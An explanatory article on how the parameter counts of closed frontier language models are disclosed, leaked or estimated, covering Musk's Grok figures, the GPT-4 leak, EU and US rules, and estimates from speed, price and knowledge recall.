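Elon Musk talks about model size far more freely than the heads of the other large developers. His company xAI published the weights of Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters, in March 2024. It launched Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025 without giving their parameter counts. At an investment conference that November, Musk described Grok 5 as "a 6 trillion parameter model" and said that Grok 3 and 4 were based on one with 3 trillion, according to a transcript by The Singju Post. He added that Grok 5 had other special features he couldn't discuss in public.

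In April 2026 he said Grok 4.20 had 0.5 trillion parameters and listed models in training with up to 10 trillion. Geeky Gadgets' *Inside the Grok 5 Roadmap* gives his planned sizes as 1 trillion for Grok 4.4, 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5, and 6 and 10 trillion for two versions of Grok 5. The table compares the main figures with what followed.

| Model | Parameters, according to Musk | Date of the figure | Status by mid-November 2026 |
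|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | November 2025 | Released in February and July 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 trillion | April 2026 | Already in use when he gave the figure |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | April 2026 | Released in July 2026 |
| Unnamed model | 2 trillion | July 2026 | Not clearly matched to a release |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion, later 6 and 10 trillion | November 2025 and April 2026 | Not released |

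Musk could know the figures for Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, because those models existed when he described them. The figures are presumably total parameter counts. If they are right, Grok 4.20 had only a sixth of Grok 4's 3 trillion parameters, despite its higher version number.

Elon Musk's figures for unreleased models are forecasts, and his forecasts about Grok 5 have been unreliable. In August 2025 he promised it by the end of the year. At a conference that November he moved the release to the first quarter of 2026. A year later it still wasn't out, and he was predicting it would surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

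Smaller models arrived in the meantime. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) covered the July release, and *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) followed in August. (Musk's SpaceX acquired xAI in February, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI.) By November, Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining. One of these may be the 2-trillion-parameter model that Musk announced in July, but the dates alone don't show which. Despite the delay, xAI may have trained the 6-trillion-parameter model and found it too weak or too expensive to release, or it may have changed the design.

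SpaceX's filing for a stock market listing, published in May 2026, was less precise. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that SpaceX expects the next generation of Grok to reach "multiple trillions of parameters", which could mean 2 trillion or 10 trillion. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in such filings, so SpaceX's lawyers had reason to remove any number that might change. The filing supports the claim that xAI planned larger models, but not either of the sizes Musk gave for Grok 5.

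### Musk's figures for Claude

In the same April remarks, Musk put Claude Sonnet at 1 trillion parameters and Claude Opus at 5 trillion. He has no evident access to Anthropic's records. The names are also ambiguous, because Anthropic has sold several generations of each model, and these may differ in size.

Musk could have heard the figures from someone who had worked at Anthropic, or his engineers could have estimated them from Claude's price and speed. Anthropic has agreed to pay Musk's company SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). A supplier may learn how many chips its customer uses, which hints at the scale of the service, but not how many parameters the customer's models have, since the same number of chips can serve a few copies of a large model or many copies of a small one. Nothing public indicates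 that Musk's figures came from this arrangement, and Axios reported on it a month after he gave them.

He also had a reason to favour high figures for Claude. By his numbers, Grok 4.20 was half the size of Sonnet and a tenth the size of Opus, which would make its weaker results look respectable for a small model. His round figures are still plausible in scale, and outsiders working from prices and hardware have also estimated that Anthropic's largest models have trillions of parameters. But his figures are at best an informed guess by a rival, and shouldn't count as a disclosure.

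Anthropic has made no known public response. Its silence isn't evidence either way, because it never discloses the size of its models and would be silent whether the figure was right or wrong.

### Where 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 came from

The most widely repeated parameter count for a closed model, GPT-4, began as a leak. In June 2023 George Hotz, a programmer and entrepreneur, said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. In July SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account, describing a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion total parameters, 120 layers and 16 experts. According to this account, the model used two experts and about 280 billion parameters for each token, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens.

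These details can be checked against each other but not against OpenAI's records. The 6ND rule gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. However, such estimates often start from the same leaked figures, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. The two accounts nearly agree on the totals but disagree about the number of experts, so at least one was wrong about the design.

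Better support came in March 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the company's developer conference that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Huang may have known the figure directly, since Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips and helps customers run large models on them, or he may have been repeating what the industry already believed. OpenAI has never confirmed it. The figure is unusually well supported for a closed model, but it applies only to the original GPT-4 of 2023.

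People who repeat the number often omit its source. The Decoder, for instance, writes that GPT-4 "reportedly" had 1.8 trillion parameters but doesn't name the report. A figure repeated without its source can easily be attributed to a different model, as happened with this one.

### How unsupported figures spread

*What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?*, an article by Lao Guo's Learning Space, says that OpenAI released GPT-6, codenamed Spud, on 14 April 2026. It says the model has 5 to 6 trillion parameters, about 10% of them active, and that this is more than three times GPT-5.4's 1.8 trillion. OpenAI has not published a parameter count for GPT-5.4, and 1.8 trillion is the leaked figure for GPT-4, which is three years older.

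No such release took place. OpenAI's new model that April was GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Moonshot's comparison table for Kimi K3, compiled in July, compares it with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6. The Spud article itself gives readers reason to doubt it. Many of its benchmark scores are approximate, such as "~90%+", and it describes several of the main claims as unverified. According to a notice at the end, the text is a summary of other material, republished for learning, and readers have to sign in to see the original. Further summaries can make the false report look better supported, because a reader who finds the same number on five websites may not realise that all five copied it from one place.

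A figure can also begin as someone's inference. After a leak revealed in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos was larger than Opus, a commentator inferred that Mythos had 10 trillion parameters, though Anthropic had given no number. Nesov's estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI were serving models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters by autumn 2026 is compatible with this, but it's also an inference, based on hardware and prices. A reader who sees only "Mythos, 10 trillion" can't tell whether the figure was inferred or came from a technical report.

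Musk's figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5 went the other way, from a public statement to a supposed leak. He gave it, along with 3 trillion for Grok 4, in his interview at the conference. In January 2026 a marketing consultant posted the 6 trillion figure on X as part of a "Grok 5 leak". IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026) repeated that description, although it traces most of the excitement to Musk's remarks at the conference. R&D World also listed the figure among "leaked specifications" and called Grok 4's 3 trillion "rumored". These labels obscured the most useful fact about the numbers, that they came from the head of the company, who stood to gain from them.

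Developers choose a model's size and the amount of its training data separately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than five times as many total parameters as V4-Flash but was trained on only 3% more text. Misinterpretations spread with the reported numbers, as when IBTimes UK quoted a post reasoning that Grok 5 had trained on twice as much data as Grok 4 because it had twice as many parameters.

After Kimi K3 launched, the commentator Min Choi pointed out that Grok 4.5 had about 1.5 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 2.8 trillion, while tasks on Kimi cost about three times as much, according to *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* (2026), a Russian news report. He took this as evidence that xAI's design is efficient. Kimi K3's count comes from weights that anyone can inspect, and Grok 4.5's matches a size that Musk had announced before the release. Even if both counts are right, they are totals,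 and the computation per token depends mainly on active parameters. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, but xAI has not published the number for Grok 4.5. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model writes and on the seller's profit margin.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires developers to record the size of their models. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the architecture, the number of parameters and the computation used in training, and must give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They don't have to publish this documentation, and the authorities must protect trade secrets. Providers must publish a summary of the training data, but it doesn't cover the number of parameters.

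The Act also gives companies that build products on a model a right to some documentation, including the model's number of parameters. On the standard form in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, developers record the total to at least two significant figures for the authorities but give other companies only a range. The top range is "more than 1 trillion", so a customer couldn't tell a model with 1.5 trillion parameters from one with 10 trillion. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing what they record, but doesn't require them to.

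DeepSeek appears to have followed the Model Documentation Form in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its public documentation for V4 uses many of the form's headings, from "model dependencies" to "required hardware", and gives exact sizes where the form would let a developer give customers a range. DeepSeek had already published the weights, so it had nothing to lose by disclosing the sizes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code, so the EU's AI Office can obtain their parameter counts even though the public can't. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't contain the form, but the AI Act still requires it to keep documentation.

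American state laws require less disclosure about size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new one. The report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and, for the largest developers, assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to include a parameter count. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and RL. According to Kaplan, most Claude models of 2026 fall below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and serious incidents, and doesn't require developers to publish parameter counts.

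Public pressure has not led developers to disclose the missing information. Academic researchers led from Stanford University compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how their models are built and used. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the researchers had changed the criteria. IBM scored 95. xAI tied for last place with 14, a month after Musk had given the sizes of three of its models.

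## Estimating size from price and speed

Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their main models, outsiders have to estimate them from the services these companies sell. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one internal dimension of some OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, through the public interface. Their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, reports that OpenAI and Google then added defences that block the attack or make it more expensive. Most estimates instead start from a model's speed and price, which any customer can see.

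### The speed limit set by memory

Each time a model writes a token, the chips have to read the parameters it uses from memory. For a single user with a short prompt, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets a ceiling on speed:

highest speed = memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read from memory per second. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and stores each in one byte, so generating each token requires reading 100 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip reads at most 3.35 terabytes per second, and eight of them read 26.8 terabytes per second. The ceiling on generation speed is therefore 26.8 trillion / 100 billion, or about 270 tokens per second.

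A developer can raise this ceiling without making the model smaller. Storing each parameter in half a byte doubles it to about 540. Speculative decoding raises it again. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the average yield when the draft model proposes γ tokens and the large model accepts each with probability α:

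tokens per pass = (1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

If the draft model proposes five tokens and the acceptance rate is 80%, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens. Running the draft model also takes time, so the real gain is smaller. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, calculated that speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of a 405-billion-parameter model at about the same cost per token.

Real services run well below the theoretical limit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a similar calculation to 111 test runs of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The chips achieved only about 30% of their stated bandwidth, partly because they had to exchange data with one another. Each step took another 5 milliseconds, regardless of how many users the chips were serving. If the same figures held for the model in the example, it would take about 17 milliseconds per token and write about 57 tokens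 per second, a fifth of the limit.

Adding chips increases bandwidth but also the time the chips spend coordinating. Erdil therefore finds that the maximum speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its size. Google's PaLM models fit this pattern. The 540-billion-parameter version was 68 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter version but took only 8 times as long per token (32 milliseconds against 4).

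### Many sizes for one speed

To estimate a model's size, outsiders run the calculation backwards from a measured speed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives speeds of 42 to 45 tokens per second for that model on four cloud services. The number of parameters the chips read in each pass is then

parameters read = (bandwidth × share achieved × tokens per pass) / (speed × bytes per parameter)

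The table applies this to a speed of 42 tokens per second. The second system is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with a combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. The systems are examples, and Claude may run on other hardware.

| Hardware | Bytes per parameter | Share of bandwidth achieved | Tokens per pass | Parameters read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100 chips | 2 | 30% | 1 | 96 billion |
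| 8 H100 chips | 1 | 30% | 1 | 190 billion |
| 8 H100 chips | 1 | 100% | 1 | 640 billion |
| 8 H100 chips | 0.5 | 30% | 2 | 770 billion |
| GB200 rack | 1 | 30% | 1 | 4.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 0.5 | 30% | 2 | 16 trillion |

The same speed could come from models whose sizes differ by a factor of about 170. Including the fixed 5-millisecond delay would lower each size estimate by at most about a fifth. Even if the hardware and settings were known, speed would give only an upper limit on size, because a provider can run a small model slowly to serve more people at once.

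Open-weight models show how much the provider matters. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured the speed of such models at many providers in late 2025. Sending each request for DeepSeek-V3.2 to a well-performing provider raised the average speed by about 90% over DeepSeek's own service. An outsider who applied the formula to both speeds would get two sizes for one model, nearly twofold apart. (Some providers may have compressed the model, which would account for part of the difference. The team also collected its data through its own routing service, so it had an interest in finding that routing helps.)

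Long prompts also complicate size estimates, because the chips have to process the earlier text too. A September 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* examined the wait before the first token appears. This wait grew with the square of the prompt's length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Slow responses to long prompts may therefore reflect a model's design as much as its size.

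### From active to total parameters

For a single user, speed depends on active parameters, because the chips read only the experts that a token uses. A model with 100 billion active parameters has the same maximum speed whether it has 500 billion in total or 3 trillion, as long as the hardware can hold it. An outsider who wants to estimate total parameters from active ones has to guess the ratio between them. In the leaked description of GPT-4, about 16% of the parameters are active. In the recent open-weight models that Raschka lists in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, the share is about 3%. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have about 640 billion in total at the first ratio and 3.3 trillion at the second.

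Commercial services complicate this further by processing many users' tokens together in a batch. The chips read an expert if any token in the batch needs it. If tokens choose their experts at random, Erdil's formula for the share of experts read is

share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where b is the number of tokens in the batch and s is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. For Kimi K2, with 384 experts and 8 per token, s is 48. One token uses 2% of the experts, 10 tokens use 19%, and 100 tokens use 88%. In a busy service, then, the chips read nearly the whole model in every pass, and the sizes in the table above are closer to total parameters than to active ones. A customer can't see the size of the batch, so an outsider who has measured the speed doesn't know which of the two numbers it constrains.

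### Why price is a weaker guide

Batching affects cost even more than speed. Suppose eight H100 chips rent for $2 an hour each and run a dense model with 100 billion parameters at its ceiling of 268 tokens per second. With one user, a million tokens cost about $17. If a hundred users share each reading of the parameters, each user gets nearly the same speed, and the cost falls to about 17 cents per million tokens. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, says in Dwarkesh's interview *Reiner Pope* (2026) that serving users without batching can cost a thousand times as much.

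An outsider also doesn't know what the developer pays for its chips, how much of the time they are idle or how much profit it makes. One model can have several prices. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 at half the standard rate to customers who can wait and at 2.5 times the standard rate to those who want priority, a fivefold range. Google priced Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon identically, and Willison reports that it scheduled both prices to double on 1 December 2026.

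Pope argues that prices are still informative, because competitors will undercut sellers who charge much more than their costs. This should apply best to open-weight models, which any provider can offer. But Li and colleagues found that neither total nor active parameters were enough to explain the prices of large open-weight models. Most providers charged within 5% of the official price for popular models, even though their speeds varied widely. Competitors put less pressure on the price of a closed model, since nobody can sell it without the developer's permission.

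Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, estimated size from price alone. For each year from 2024 to 2026, they fitted a curve to models with known parameter counts, then used it to estimate the sizes of closed models from their input prices. They estimated 46 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 14 to 150 trillion, and 11 trillion for GPT-5.4. Their estimate for the older and cheaper GPT-5.2 was higher, at 74 trillion, because it used the 2025 curve. For the expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, the method gave about 145,000 trillion, which they reject.

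Their estimates for 2026 imply that a model with twice the input price has four times the parameters. By that rule, Gemini 4 Carbon would have grown from about 7 trillion to 29 trillion parameters when its price doubled.

### Epoch AI's estimate of December 2024

The best-known estimate from speed and price is in Erdil (2024), *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. Parameter counts had risen about a thousandfold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and another tenfold to GPT-4, if the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion is right. On that trend, the largest models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

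Some of the evidence came from open-weight models. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, outscored the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks. This showed that a much smaller model could be as good, but not that OpenAI had built one. For that, Erdil compared the speeds and prices of OpenAI's own models:

| Model | Output speed (tokens per second) | Price per million output tokens |
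|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |

He then used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. A version about one eighth the size of GPT-4 best matched GPT-4o's speed and price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost $15, so Erdil guessed that it was larger. He warned that his GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but The Decoder reported the estimate without that margin.

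The uncertainty is probably larger. The estimate is a fraction of GPT-4's leaked size, so any error in the leaked figure carries over. It also assumes that GPT-4o has the same ratio of active to total parameters as GPT-4, which would give it about 35 billion active parameters. Kimi K2 has nearly that many active parameters but more than 1 trillion in total. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4o was much cheaper to run than GPT-4, but weaker evidence that it had 200 billion parameters in total.

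Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

Nobody outside the companies can properly check the first forecast. GPT-5 is evidence against the forecast if OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o's base model, as Kourabi and Patel claim, while Grok 3 is evidence for it if Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters is right. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's 2025 paper, still described models as getting smaller and cheaper compared with 2023. In an April 2026 interview with Pope, Dwarkesh Patel said that models significantly larger than GPT-4 had appeared only in the previous six months. Larger models therefore seem to have returned, but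 for most developers later than Erdil expected.

The second forecast runs until about 2028. If Nesov is right that Anthropic and OpenAI were serving models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters by autumn 2026, the largest models were already 6 to 11 times the size of GPT-4.

Like Nesov, Patel said developers had been waiting for hardware with enough memory. Pope thought bandwidth mattered more, because a developer can spread a large model over several racks but can't use the racks' bandwidth in parallel for the same token. Nvidia's move from groups of 8 closely connected chips to racks of 72 let many more chips read one model at once. The change makes Erdil's method harder to apply, since a speed that pointed to a small model in 2024 could come from a much larger one in 2026.

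Epoch AI's later work has improved the calculation but hasn't made closed models easier to measure. Its May 2026 study used the open-weight Kimi K2.6 to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce, and noted that outsiders know little about the design of closed models. Pope uses 100 billion active parameters for a frontier model in his calculations, as a rough assumption.

### GPT-5.5 as a test

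OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which has a new base model, in April 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that larger models are often slower to serve, but that this one matches GPT-5.4's speed per token. The wording implies that GPT-5.5 is larger, though OpenAI doesn't say so. Estimating size from speed, on the assumption that both models run on the same hardware and software, would wrongly suggest that they are the same size if GPT-5.5 is in fact larger.

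OpenAI credits the speed to changes in how it serves the model. It designed GPT-5.5 for racks of GB200 and GB300 chips and used its own AI systems to improve the serving software. A better way of dividing work among the processors increased speed by more than 20%, which could offset a similar increase in the number of parameters read. Hardware could offset a much larger increase, because a GB200 rack has about 21 times the bandwidth of eight H100 chips. If GPT-5.4 ran on older systems, GPT-5.5 could be several times larger and still match its speed.

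The price, by contrast, suggests a larger model. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 costs twice as much for both. That would make it four times as large on the 2026 curve by Premoli and colleagues. But Zvi, in *GPT-5.5*, points out that Anthropic was charging $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7, so OpenAI may simply have raised its price to match a rival's. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 needs fewer tokens for the same programming tasks, which would let it charge more per token without raising the cost of each task as much.

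A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* instead estimated GPT-5.5's size from the memory of the racks it probably runs on, about 14 terabytes for GB200 and 20 for GB300. The commenter guessed 6 to 7 trillion total parameters, or 12 to 15 trillion if OpenAI stores them in a more compact format, but thought the larger range was too big a jump from GPT-5. OpenAI could also have chosen a smaller model and used the remaining memory to serve more users.

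## Estimating size from what a model remembers

Anyone who can send a model questions can test what it remembers, which, unlike its speed and price, doesn't depend on how its developer serves it. Because a network stores only a few bits per parameter, a model that recalls many unrelated facts must have many parameters. In April 2026 Bojie Li used his test of obscure facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, to estimate the sizes of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. That figure spread on Twitter before a reanalysis cut it to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised paper puts it at 4.7 trillion.

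### From a test score to a parameter count

Li divided the original 1,400 questions into seven equal-sized levels of obscurity. The first level includes the capital of Norway, the third the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the seventh the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Of these questions, 557 came from Wikidata and 401 from GPT-5. Another 345 named a computer scientist and asked for the person's field and one paper, colleague or institution connected with them, a combination that is harder to guess than the field alone.

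Li sorted the questions by putting them to six models of increasing ability. The smallest had 0.5 billion parameters, the fifth was Kimi K2.5 with about 1 trillion, and the last was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unknown. A question's level depends on the first model to answer it correctly, and level seven holds the questions that none could answer. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't, which usually meant the questions were ambiguous.

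In the original version, a correct answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a point. A model's accuracy was the average of its seven level scores. Li then fitted a straight line to 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(size in billions)

A tenfold increase in size therefore goes with a rise of 14.7 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li turned the formula round:

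size in billions = 10^((accuracy − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.719. Subtracting 0.132 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.993, and 10^3.993 billion is about 9.8 trillion parameters. Li's figure of 9.7 trillion differs only because of rounding.

The size estimate grows exponentially with accuracy, so one percentage point changes it by about 17%, and ten points change it nearly fivefold. The open models' scores were typically about 4 points from the line, so Li gave a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction. For GPT-5.5, that range was 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters.

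Li also left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the other 88. The median error was a factor of 1.59, and 88% of the estimates were within a factor of three. This check somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Li had already excluded models that refused unusually often or had lost recall in post-training. An outsider can count a closed model's refusals but can't tell how much post-training has damaged its recall.

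### Why the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion

Two researchers reran Li's code and published a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. Li had written that a level's score could be negative, but the code raised every negative score to zero. This helps small models most, because they guess more often when they don't know. A model that answers 5% of a level correctly and 60% wrongly should score −0.55, but the code gave it zero. Raising the small models' scores flattens the fitted line, so the same lead in accuracy corresponds to many more parameters. When negative scores were kept, a tenfold increase in size corresponded to about 28 points instead of 15.

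They also found 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers, mostly in the harder levels. In a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, at least two established researchers shared the name. Another question was about the highest peak in Bangladesh, and Li's answer conflicts with newer surveys.

The table shows the estimates before and after both corrections, in trillions of parameters.

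| Model | Actual size | Li's original estimate | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not published | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | Not published | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not published | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not published | 40.8 | 4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 | 3.1 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 had helped sort the questions, which inflated their scores. Among the models of known size, the corrections brought the estimates for Kimi K2.5 and R1 closer to their actual sizes and barely changed the estimate for V3.

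The two researchers saw the drop to 1.5 trillion as a sign that the method depends too much on how one scores the answers, and didn't offer that figure as their own estimate of GPT-5.5's size. The corrected line fitted the open models less well, and its 90% range for GPT-5.5 ran from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, which overlaps with Li's original range. A reader objected that removing the adjustment doesn't make the method more correct, since any scoring formula is arbitrary and the unadjusted one predicts the known sizes worse. That is a reasonable defence of raising negative scores to zero, but it doesn't justify telling readers that the scores were unadjusted.

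Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and had posted the work knowing it was premature. He also listed the estimates for GPT-5.5 under different choices, again in trillions:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative level scores | Line fitted to all open models | Line fitted to mixture-of-experts models only |
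|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot occur | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Half a point | Raised to zero | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Half a point | Kept | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| One point | Raised to zero | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| One point | Kept | 1.9 | 2.6 |

(The original settings give 8.8 here because these figures are for GPT-5.5 without thinking, whereas the published 9.7 used the higher-scoring version with thinking.)

Li had chosen the settings that best fitted the open models, but the best-fitting choice depends on which open models are included. Raising negative scores to zero improves the fit across all open models but makes it slightly worse when only mixture-of-experts models are used. The three settings that fit best agree on roughly 8 trillion parameters, but the first of them gave 4.7 trillion after Li had cleaned up the questions and updated the set of open models. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate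 the size of closed models and that he should have reported a range.

### The revised version

Li's revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no level can have a negative score. It also drops 89 faulty questions and uses 93 open-weight models. The new line is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(size in billions)

GPT-5.5 now scores 0.826, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of about 1.5 to 15 trillion. The median error on open models is a factor of 1.48. A small penalty would have fitted the open models slightly better, but Li preferred a rule with no settings that a researcher could adjust to get a desired answer.

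Scoring without a penalty for wrong answers still favours some developers over others. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking fell from 3.6 trillion parameters to 0.54 trillion, while the estimate for GPT-4.1 is 2.2 trillion. GPT-4.1 nearly always guesses when it can't recall an obscure fact, which can only raise its score, while Opus 4.7 more often declines to answer. A two-point penalty for each wrong answer would reverse their order, with estimates of 1.5 trillion for Opus 4.7 and 1.3 trillion for GPT-4.1.

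The general relationship between recall and size still holds, as does the finding that release date makes little difference. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters also predict recall better than active parameters do, accounting for 67% of the variation in scores in the revised data, compared with 41% for active parameters. The reanalysis suggests that the practical difference is smaller, partly because the active counts fall in a narrow range. In the original data, the median error was a factor of 1.69 with active parameters and 1.49 with total parameters.

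### What can still mislead the estimate

The largest model used to fit the line is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the only others that reach 1 trillion are versions of Kimi K2. Any estimate above 1.6 trillion assumes that the line stays straight, which it can't do forever because it would reach 100% accuracy at about 58 trillion. If it flattens well before that, the method underestimates the largest models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, came out after the revision and could extend the line, but a single model may not help much. For V4-Pro, the line gives an estimate of 2.2 trillion with thinking and 0.18 trillion without.

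Refusals can make a large model look small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters on the revised line. On level five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 declined 85%. These refusals suggest a simpler explanation for the gap than a model a twentieth the size, though Anthropic could have released one. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

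What a model remembers also depends on its training data. Li tested which computer scientists the models recognised and found that citation measures explained only about a third of the variation. Models nearly always recognised people who had created widely used software, even those with few citations, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names. For the most prominent institutions and places, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. To recall a fact, a model seems to need many training documents that state that particular fact.

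Removing obscure pages to make room for code therefore makes a developer's models look smaller than they are, and repeating reference works makes them look larger. Estimates for open models, whose sizes are known, can be far off. The revised line puts DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at 1.5 trillion, and an Olmo model with 32 billion at 12 billion. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on several times as much text as Olmo's developers used, which may explain part of the difference. One commenter on the reanalysis expected the method to underestimate sizes by more over time, because developers gain little commercially from teaching a model very obscure facts.

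Size estimates are also uncertain because they can change when thinking is turned on. Li originally estimated Grok 4.20 at 110 billion parameters without thinking and 540 billion with it, and the reanalysis still found nearly a fourfold gap. On the revised line the order reverses, with about 690 billion without thinking and 460 billion with it. Both are near Musk's figure of 0.5 trillion. Grok 3 and Grok 4 come out at about 2 trillion, compared with his figure of 3 trillion. This agreement mildly supports both the method and Musk's figures, but nobody has confirmed his figures, and under the original scoring one of the two estimates for Grok 4.20 would have contradicted him.

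OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 reportedly share a base model, which would make them the same size. But the revised line gives 390 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 2.1 trillion for o3. The 90% ranges overlap, so a model of around 900 billion parameters could have produced both scores. If they do share a base model, a fivefold difference between two estimates doesn't show that one model is larger.

Li also used the test to look for shared base models. When two unrelated models are both wrong about an obscure fact, they almost never give the same wrong answer. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong, their answers matched 56% of the time. The figure was 89% for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and Anthropic describes Opus 4.1 as a post-training update. It was below 10% for successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Li infers that OpenAI trained these versions separately or changed the base model substantially,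 which conflicts with Kourabi and Patel's claim that the GPT-5 series shares GPT-4o's base. But each comparison rests on only 11 to 48 questions, and heavy mid-training might also change a model's wrong answers.

### Lower bounds from famous texts

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tries to establish only the minimum size of a closed model. The method uses texts that almost every developer has trained on, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution, rather than obscure facts. The model receives a few consecutive words and has to supply the next one, and a program can check the answer without another model as judge. Larger models remember more of the exact wording.

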